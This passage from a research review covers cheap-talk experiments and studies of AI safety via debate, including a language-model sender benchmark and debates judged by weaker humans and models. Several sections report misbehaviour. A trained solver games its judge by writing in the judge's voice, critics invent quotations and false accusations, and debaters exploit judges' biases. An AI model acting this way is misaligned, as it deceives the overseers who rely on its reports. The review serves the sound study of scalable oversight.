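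The difficulty of the game probably matters too. In *Cheap Talk Games*, the same Taiwanese subjects played a version with five states and a version with three. They revealed too much in the five-state game, as people had in an earlier experiment with the same design, but came closer to equilibrium in the simpler three-state game.

### Two advisers and two questions

In Battaglini's construction, the receiver asks each adviser about the matter on which he isn't biased, and must ignore half of what each adviser says. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested whether people would do this. They ran eight games with 492 students in Taiwan, each of whom played 50 rounds.

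The truth had two parts: left or right, and up or down. The receiver earned the most by choosing the matching pair. If the truth was left and up, adviser 1 wanted her to choose left and down, and adviser 2 wanted her to choose right and up. She could therefore trust adviser 1 about left or right and adviser 2 about up or down. The percentages below come from the last 30 rounds. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

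| Game | Receiver finds the truth |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 39% |
| Two advisers | 48% |
| Two advisers, each always sharing the receiver's interest on his own question | 73% |
| Two advisers, each allowed to answer only his own question | 84% |

A second adviser helped, but much less than the theory predicts. In theory, honesty is an equilibrium in all three games with two advisers. In the basic version, the trouble arose when an adviser's favourite choice differed from the receiver's on both questions. When the truth was left and down, for example, adviser 1 wanted right and up, and he recommended that 47% of the time. If the receiver had taken "right" from him and "down" from his colleague, adviser 1 would have earned nothing. But when his colleague recommended left and down, receivers followed adviser 1 on both questions a third of the time.

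Restricting each adviser to his own question removed this temptation. The receiver also no longer had to decide which half of each message to ignore, and she then almost always followed the advice.

Lai and colleagues also tested what happens when reports can contradict each other, by removing one of the four possible truths, "right and down", from the game with restricted answers. If one adviser said "right" and the other "down", the receiver knew that at least one of them was wrong. Honesty is still an equilibrium in this game, but only if the receiver responds to the contradiction by choosing "left and up" at least 80% of the time, which is correct only if both advisers were wrong. Receivers didn't do this, and the share of rounds in which the advisers reported honestly and the receiver found the truth fell from 84% to 50%. This supports the theorists who doubted equilibria that depend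 on such strange reactions to contradictions.

### Information that receivers overlook

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders: An experiment*, gave receivers a harder task in a study of 249 New York University students. Receivers had to identify a point on each of two circles, each with 360 positions. In the easiest version, each adviser was unbiased about one circle and wanted the receiver to be 60 degrees off on the other. In the last five rounds, receivers achieved 77% of the possible improvement over guessing. They found the exact answer, one of 129,600 possibilities, in 58 of 240 cases.

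In the hardest version, the advisers were biased 45 degrees in opposite directions on the first circle and 45 degrees in the same direction on the second. Full revelation is still an equilibrium, but the receiver has to compare the two circles to find the truth.

Suppose the truth is 100 degrees on both circles. One adviser exaggerates by 60 degrees, reporting 40 on the first circle and 160 on the second. The other exaggerates by 30 and reports 130 on both. From the first circle alone, the receiver can do little better than guess the midpoint, 85. But the reports are 90 degrees apart on the first circle, the sum of the two exaggerations, and 30 degrees apart on the second, their difference. The exaggerations must therefore be 60 and 30 degrees, and the truth is 100 on both circles.

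Receivers achieved only 39% of the possible improvement in this version, and 56% in an intermediate one. Across both versions, only one of 665 choices was exactly right. The advisers' reports contained much of the information needed, since most advisers exaggerated roughly in the direction of their own bias. Noise in the reports explained at most half of the loss. The rest came mostly from receivers treating the circles as separate problems. In theory, receivers should have given a report on one circle a weight of one half when deciding about the other. Vespa and Wilson estimated that the actual weights were close to zero.

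Within each circle, people reasoned fairly well. They gave more weight to the less biased adviser, and when both advisers were biased in the same direction, they subtracted something from the reports. But they failed to use a discrepancy on one question to judge an adviser's reliability on another. A judge who scores a debate point by point may lose the same kind of information.

Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, studied a situation closer to debate, in which two senders with private biases compete to influence a decision on a single question. The senders again revealed more than the equilibrium predicts, by exaggerating consistently. But the exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down. Cai and Wang saw no such decline with a single sender, so the excess honesty of early rounds may be a poor guide to what practised competitors will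 do.

### Messages that senders can't forge

Verifiable messages change behaviour in the direction theory predicts. Frechette (2017) presented experiments that varied whether senders could lie and how far they could commit to a reporting rule. When messages were verifiable, senders were more informative and receivers were more willing to act on the messages.

Commitment increased the information senders conveyed when they could lie and reduced it when they couldn't. Both effects make sense. A sender who can lie needs commitment to be believed at all. Without commitment, a sender with verifiable evidence faces unravelling, but with it he can decide in advance to reveal less. When receivers demanded stronger evidence before acting, senders supplied more of it, as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example would.

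However, people conveyed more information than the theory predicts when messages were verifiable, and less when they were not. The shortfall need not contradict Cai and Wang's results, because some of Frechette's senders could commit to a rule, and the theory predicts more information from them than from an ordinary cheap-talk sender. His results suggest that verifiability matters more in practice than the equilibrium calculations imply.

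### Eight language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender in the budget game. Each model received a state between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. For the four positive biases, the formula for the number of intervals gives maximums of seven, four, three and two, respectively.

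The original plan covered four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. Each model was to receive the same 200 states in every condition, and the study collected 39,569 messages.

The receiver was a statistical procedure that was fitted to some of the messages, paired with their states, and then estimated the states behind the others. The researchers scored the result by mutual information, scaled so that 1 means the receiver can always tell which twentieth of the range the state is in, and 0 means it gets no information about the state.

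| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages exclude Llama, which broke the formatting rules in 16% of its messages. Like people, the models conveyed less information as the bias grew, but still far more than the theoretical limit. Results were almost the same whether the prompt told the models to maximise their own payoff or stressed honesty.

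The models usually reported the true state plus their bias. With a state of 0.30 and a bias of 0.12, the typical message was 0.42. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the messages were within 0.002 of this sum. A receiver who has seen enough messages can subtract the bias and recover the state almost exactly.

This is not an equilibrium, as the finance director would find if she subtracted $25,000 from every request. But the models answered each question once and never learned how the receiver had responded. They also had no reason to play the equilibrium with a receiver who had already learned to interpret their messages. In the budget example, a department head with a bias of $120,000 misses his ideal by that amount if the director learns the truth, but his typical miss in the best equilibrium is $223,000. Transparency therefore served the models better than vagueness, and the experiment can't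 show what they would do if the reverse were true.

### What the models could do when told how

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models were honest because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. They told each model that the equilibrium divides the range into intervals, and gave it the number of intervals. The reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, at 84% to 99%.

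The formula is standard in textbooks, so the models may have remembered it instead of deriving it. To test whether they were merely following the instruction, the researchers gave them a number of intervals that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and gave intervals from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 gave the true intervals at most 2% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% when it was told the correct number, so it may only have been fitting intervals to whatever number it received.

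Using the hint increased the sender's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The capable models could be strategically vague but didn't choose to be. Without the hint, no reasoning model adopted the equilibrium, although these models correctly answered 41 of 45 test questions about what each side wanted.

The researchers almost published the opposite conclusion about what the models could do. Their original procedure took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. That works when every message is a plain number. After the hint, however, a model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, and the procedure treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the procedure found only two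 intervals and gave an information score of 0.17. Interpreting each message format separately raised the score to 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53.

A second error would have hidden the result anyway, because the method for counting intervals penalised each extra one so heavily that it could never report more than two. The researchers discovered the problems by checking the text of the messages without a statistical model. Another variant converted the messages into numerical summaries of their meaning. It made nearly complete honesty look like babbling because those summaries don't preserve the value of a number. How much a judge appears to learn from a debate can depend as heavily on who or what reads the transcript.

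### From advisers to debaters

We should not expect the same openness from debaters. The largest bias in the benchmark was 0.12, roughly equivalent to 1.2 in Cai and Wang's game, and at that level sender and receiver still want nearly the same thing. The benchmark did not include biases of 0.25 or more, where the theory predicts that a lone sender reveals nothing.

The models' strategy of naming their preferred action would also stop working. It reveals the state in the budget game because the preferred budget rises and falls with the true need. A debater assigned to argue for A would say "A" every time, so the judge could not recover the truth by subtracting the debater's bias.

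A debater might still tell the truth when lying would help it win, if earlier training has made it reluctant to lie. The judge would then learn more than the zero-sum result allows, but the gain would come from that training rather than from the rules of the debate, and it might disappear after further training that rewards only winning.

Researchers have begun to train models on games of this kind. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a sender whose reward depends on how the receiver acts. The receiver is another language model that doesn't change during training. Under this arrangement, the consultant for B would gradually stop making honest concessions.

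*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains three models as senders and reports that the persuasion reward rose for all of them during training. Training against receivers who update their beliefs in various imperfect ways gave better results than training against ideal reasoners. The small open-weight models trained this way persuaded better than GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model. A sender that learns the mistakes different listeners make could exploit the over-trust that Cai and Wang found in people. However, the higher reward doesn't prove that the senders became less honest, since presenting true information more clearly can also persuade.

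Results for simpler learning programs are mixed. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses a sender that learns cheap talk by trial and error, with a receiver that learns faster. The two develop an informative language if their interests agree, but no stable language emerges if their interests differ. Condorelli and Furlan simulated programs with different interests, in which both sides learn by reinforcement, and found substantial communication, though it tended to decline as the bias grew. Debaters who want opposite verdicts have far less reason to communicate honestly than those programs, which faced the moderate conflict of the budget game.

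## Experiments: AI debates before weaker judges

The zero-sum result implies that a judge gains nothing from two debaters who both know the answer and play their best if she can check none of what they say. Yet judges in several experiments did better after a debate. They may have been able to check something, such as a quotation, in which case removing the checks should remove the gain. They may also have worked out part of the answer themselves, which experimenters can measure by asking them to answer without a debate. Or the debaters may have argued half-heartedly for answers they took to be false, in which case training them purely to win would shrink the gain. Experimenters can test for an effect of competition itself by replacing the opponent with a second adviser who has no reason to attack the first. No experiment seems to have made all these comparisons on the same questions.

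### Quotations from a text the judge cannot read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people argue for opposite answers in one or two turns. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, this did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Later experimenters hid the passage from the judge and let the debaters quote it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that people judged more accurately after debates between skilled human debaters than after consultancies, although debates between GPT-4 models did not help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between language models improved judges' accuracy, and improved it more when the debaters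 were more persuasive.

A genuine quotation is a verifiable message, and the judges made the kind of mistakes one would expect with such messages. Khan and colleagues traced most wrong verdicts in debates to the debater defending the correct answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations. In consultancies, by far the most common problem was that the judge failed to extract the key evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that human consultants in the earlier study often hid it. In a debate, an opponent can produce evidence that a consultant would withhold, if the judge allows enough time. Michael and colleagues found that ending the debate too early was a central cause of judges' mistakes, and suggested requiring at least one more round whenever a judge changed her mind.

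*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reviews the earlier results and notes that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage herself. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters' quotations, which found evidence for her. That is useful, but it doesn't show that she could judge an argument too difficult for her.

The comparison with consultancy also overstates debate's advantage. The experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. In a debate, one side always argues for the right answer. Developers would seldom ask a model to defend an answer the model thinks is wrong, so a fairer baseline is *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

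### Claims the judge cannot look up

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judges had no text to check quotations against. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with each side getting three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges' accuracy rose by 16.3 points after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

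The contrast is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher, but the reported percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

If the gain is real, verified quotations can't explain it. The judges may have used their general knowledge to tell which story was more coherent. The debaters may also have been less effective when they argued for falsehoods, since their developers had trained them to be truthful and nobody had trained them to win these debates. Repeating the experiment with debaters trained only to win would help distinguish the two explanations.

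Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something about the wider topic. After a debate on one claim, some participants answered a question about a related claim. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but this was not significantly better than guessing. Confident verdicts were more often correct. Across the two groups who judged the same claim they had seen debated, 61.3% of individual verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

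Debate helped language models less than it helped people, although most of the models below ended up more accurate than the people. The models could already answer many of the questions, which left less room for improvement.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
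| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, lost about 25 points. The equilibrium models do not account for this kind of failure of judgement.

### Judges who respond to style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured one such failure in 369 people. Each read a debate between two language models about who was guilty in a detective story. One model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story. The experimenters gave each debater preselected facts that favoured its side. The debaters could argue about what the evidence meant, but could not invent any.

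The experimenters then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, to be full of jargon, to anchor on an early piece of information, or to contain logical fallacies. They rewrote the true side as often as the false one. On average, rewriting raised the rewritten side's share of the verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. The effects of the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. These figures probably overstate what such styles do in ordinary debates, because the experimenters kept only the rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six language-model judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it.

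The first speaker won 63% of debates when it accused the culprit and 59% when it accused an innocent person, so the judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. These results are close to the zero-sum prediction that a debater wins equally often whether or not it is right. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of the apparent advantage of speaking first may come from two of the culprits being harder to identify.

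Some judges did use the evidence. Among those who explained their verdict, judges who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Only 30% of judges correctly noticed which side had been rewritten, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence might improve their accuracy, although those who already do so may just be better at solving mysteries.

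### Several judges instead of one

A debater trained to win could learn to exploit its judge's consistent mistakes. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win and that a jury of different judges might reduce the danger, as Carro and colleagues report.

Carro and colleagues tested this idea by combining people's verdicts by majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the final accuracy to 65.3%, the highest that people reached in the study. But the people whose verdicts were combined had individually been right 61.3% of the time, so voting added between one and four points, and the debate accounted for most of the rise. Letting people discuss the case after the debate didn't help.

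In the experiments with language models, the researchers instructed some judges to begin with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. Seven judges were no more accurate than three. After discussion, the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of a panel of seven drawn from different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

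Among the seven copies, a judge in the minority gave in to the majority 16.5% of the time when it had the right answer, but only 8.6% of the time when it had the wrong one. On the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. So discussion favoured the truth only on the mixed panels. The judges on those panels also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the personas made the difference.

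All the debaters in these trials argued for fixed positions and did not adapt to the jury. A debater trained against a particular jury might find the mistakes its members share.

### Problems the judge can work on herself

When the judge sees the whole problem, the debaters no longer have a hidden text to reveal, but they can still help by pointing to a step she should check. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested such debates in mathematics, coding, logic and other subjects, with mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate offered little benefit over asking the judge directly, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

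One reason was that the judge couldn't do the final check. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge chose wrongly because it made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw, but the judge failed to use this. Theoretical protocols in which the judge checks a single step depend on her getting that step right.

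Elasky and colleagues studied when a weaker judge can use such help. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. The same model, acting as a critic, then argued that the solution was correct or that it was incorrect. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. In both cases, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

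They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well she identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who always gives the same verdict scores badly.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
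| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. This mistake matters most if the verdicts serve as rewards, because accepting wrong solutions teaches the model to produce more of them.

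Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The two judges that gained nothing checked less when there was a critic. With gpt-oss, the judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts it gave after a consultancy, but in 31% of those it gave after a debate. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the study can't show which one matters more.

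This is evidence for the value of a second opinion more than for competition. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, both could win, and neither had been trained to persuade. Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain. In each successful pairing, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so simply accepting the critic's opinion would have worked about as well. Relying on the critic that way would be unsafe if it were rewarded for winning. An experiment in which the critic has to attack every solution, including correct ones, would test whether these judges can cope with such an opponent.

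### Debaters told to cooperate

Chen and colleagues found that competitive debate can do worse than a single model at detecting errors in responses written by GPT-4. The responses came from RealMistake, a benchmark with 140 responses for each of three tasks: writing mathematical word problems, verifying facts, and deciding whether a question is answerable. About 62% of the responses contain an error.

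In the competitive version, one debater argued that the response contained an error and the other argued that it didn't. In the collaborative version, both had instructions to seek the truth, add what the other had missed and accept the other's valid points. The first debater's model also judged the debate, and it could see the response and the original instructions.

Chen and colleagues mainly report an F2 score, which gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms. A judge who declared every response faulty would score about 89, higher than the average for any of their protocols. The table therefore also gives approximate accuracies, derived from the published scores, in brackets after the F2 scores. The model named first is the judge.

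| Models | Competitive | Collaborative | Better single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 | 56 (57%) | 86 (64%) | 82 (64%) |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini | 80 (62%) | 86 (64%) | 82 (64%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 34 (49%) | 79 (65%) | 82 (64%) |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral Small | 64 (58%) | 82 (65%) | 82 (64%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 25 (46%) | 82 (68%) | 82 (71%) |
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 | 57 (55%) | 85 (69%) | 82 (71%) |

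Competitive debate scored lower than the better single model on both measures. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini judged its own debates with DeepSeek-R1 and recognised only about 56 of the 259 errors. A judge that called every response faulty would have been right 62% of the time.

The collaborative protocol clearly beats the competitive one, but its advantage over a single model mostly disappears when performance is measured by accuracy instead of F2. Its accuracy is level with the better model's in four pairings and slightly below DeepSeek-R1's in the other two. Much of its higher F2 score comes from flagging more responses, including correct ones. That may be worthwhile if missing an error is very harmful, but it doesn't mean the judge has become better at telling good responses from bad ones.

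Judges were less accurate with competitive debate than without it. Babbling can't explain this, because it would leave an ideal judge no worse off, so the debaters must have misled the judges. The transcripts support this, since debaters defending faulty responses misread the requirements and made overconfident claims.

The collaborative protocol also skips the debate when both models give the same initial answer, whereas the competitive one makes one model argue for an answer that neither gave. When Chen and colleagues let the competitive protocol skip these cases too, it improved but still did worse than the collaborative one in every pairing.

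A more basic objection is that the collaborative protocol removes the conflict of interest instead of solving it. The theoretical model rewards each debater for how much it tells the judge about the truth, whereas the experiment uses a prompt that asks it to be truthful. Debate was meant to handle AI systems that may have other aims, and a system with other aims might not follow such a prompt.

A program checks the debaters' quotations, so the collaborative protocol doesn't rely entirely on goodwill, but these checks account for very little of the gap. Without them, the average F2 score for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini fell from 86.20 to 86.15. It was still 85.58 after Chen and colleagues also dropped the requirements that debaters state their confidence and look for flaws in their own arguments. Quotation checks matter much less here than in the experiments with a hidden passage, because this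 judge can read the source herself.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, obtained a similar result with expert-level science and general knowledge questions. Two models that began with different answers looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge was right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after standard debates. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and that a dishonest model would threaten both protocols.

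When the two models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so her accuracy depends mainly on theirs. This works well if the models are honest and differ in what they know. If they agree on a false answer, neither argues against it. The researchers did not reward the debaters for misleading the judge in either study, so neither study shows how such a reward would affect cooperation.

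### Training debaters to win

The experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, did give debaters such a reward. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, never saw the correct answers and didn't change during training. In the baseline, the solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in which the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward rose exactly as the solver's fell.

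Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy improved at first, then declined while its reward kept rising. It began to write comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic, and did so in almost all its solutions by 60% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, while the baseline peaked at 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers consider the stability more important than the two extra points. On tasks without an answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

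Verified quotations played no part in this, and the debaters' rewards gave them no reason to stay honest. The judge was fairly capable, though, since it could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. Competition also seems to have mattered, because in preliminary runs a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver brought no improvement over the baseline. But the debate version also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch of training examples taught the model to solve problems. Slower learning may therefore explain part of the delay before the solver began to exploit the judge. Training a lone solver at the same slow rate would show how much of the delay it explains.

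The critic did not become honest. It pointed out real gaps in solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, wrote in capitals and declared flaws irrefutable. The researchers compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth is. They keep only the solver after training, so they accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver's answers improve.

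When the critic had no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing more, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore capped its visible criticism at 50 to 150 words, although the cap may also stop it from explaining a subtle mistake. They expect that without a restriction like this, debate training will usually teach the debaters to fool the judge. According to the Google DeepMind team, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) increased the solver's accuracy, but its critic also learned to mislead the judge with false criticisms.

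The problem got worse when the Google DeepMind team weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic now invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the normal judge's level. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, much as rebuttals had added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. A reply may help mainly when the judge can't detect a false accusation alone.

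The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt protocols that depend on instructions to cooperate. In one version, the critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. In another, they were to make the strongest case against every solution. Training produced the same combative critic in both versions because the reward was the same. Similarly, a solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead, because correct answers were easier to defend. Debaters trained for their effect on the judge would probably follow an instruction to be truthful only while doing so increased their reward.

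Rewarding the critic for the truth didn't solve the problem either. The researchers first trained it on the correct answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. But when they then rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, it improved only slowly. It could recognise a wrong solution, but convincing this judge was much harder, perhaps because arguments rarely changed the judge's verdicts or because those verdicts were too noisy to learn from.
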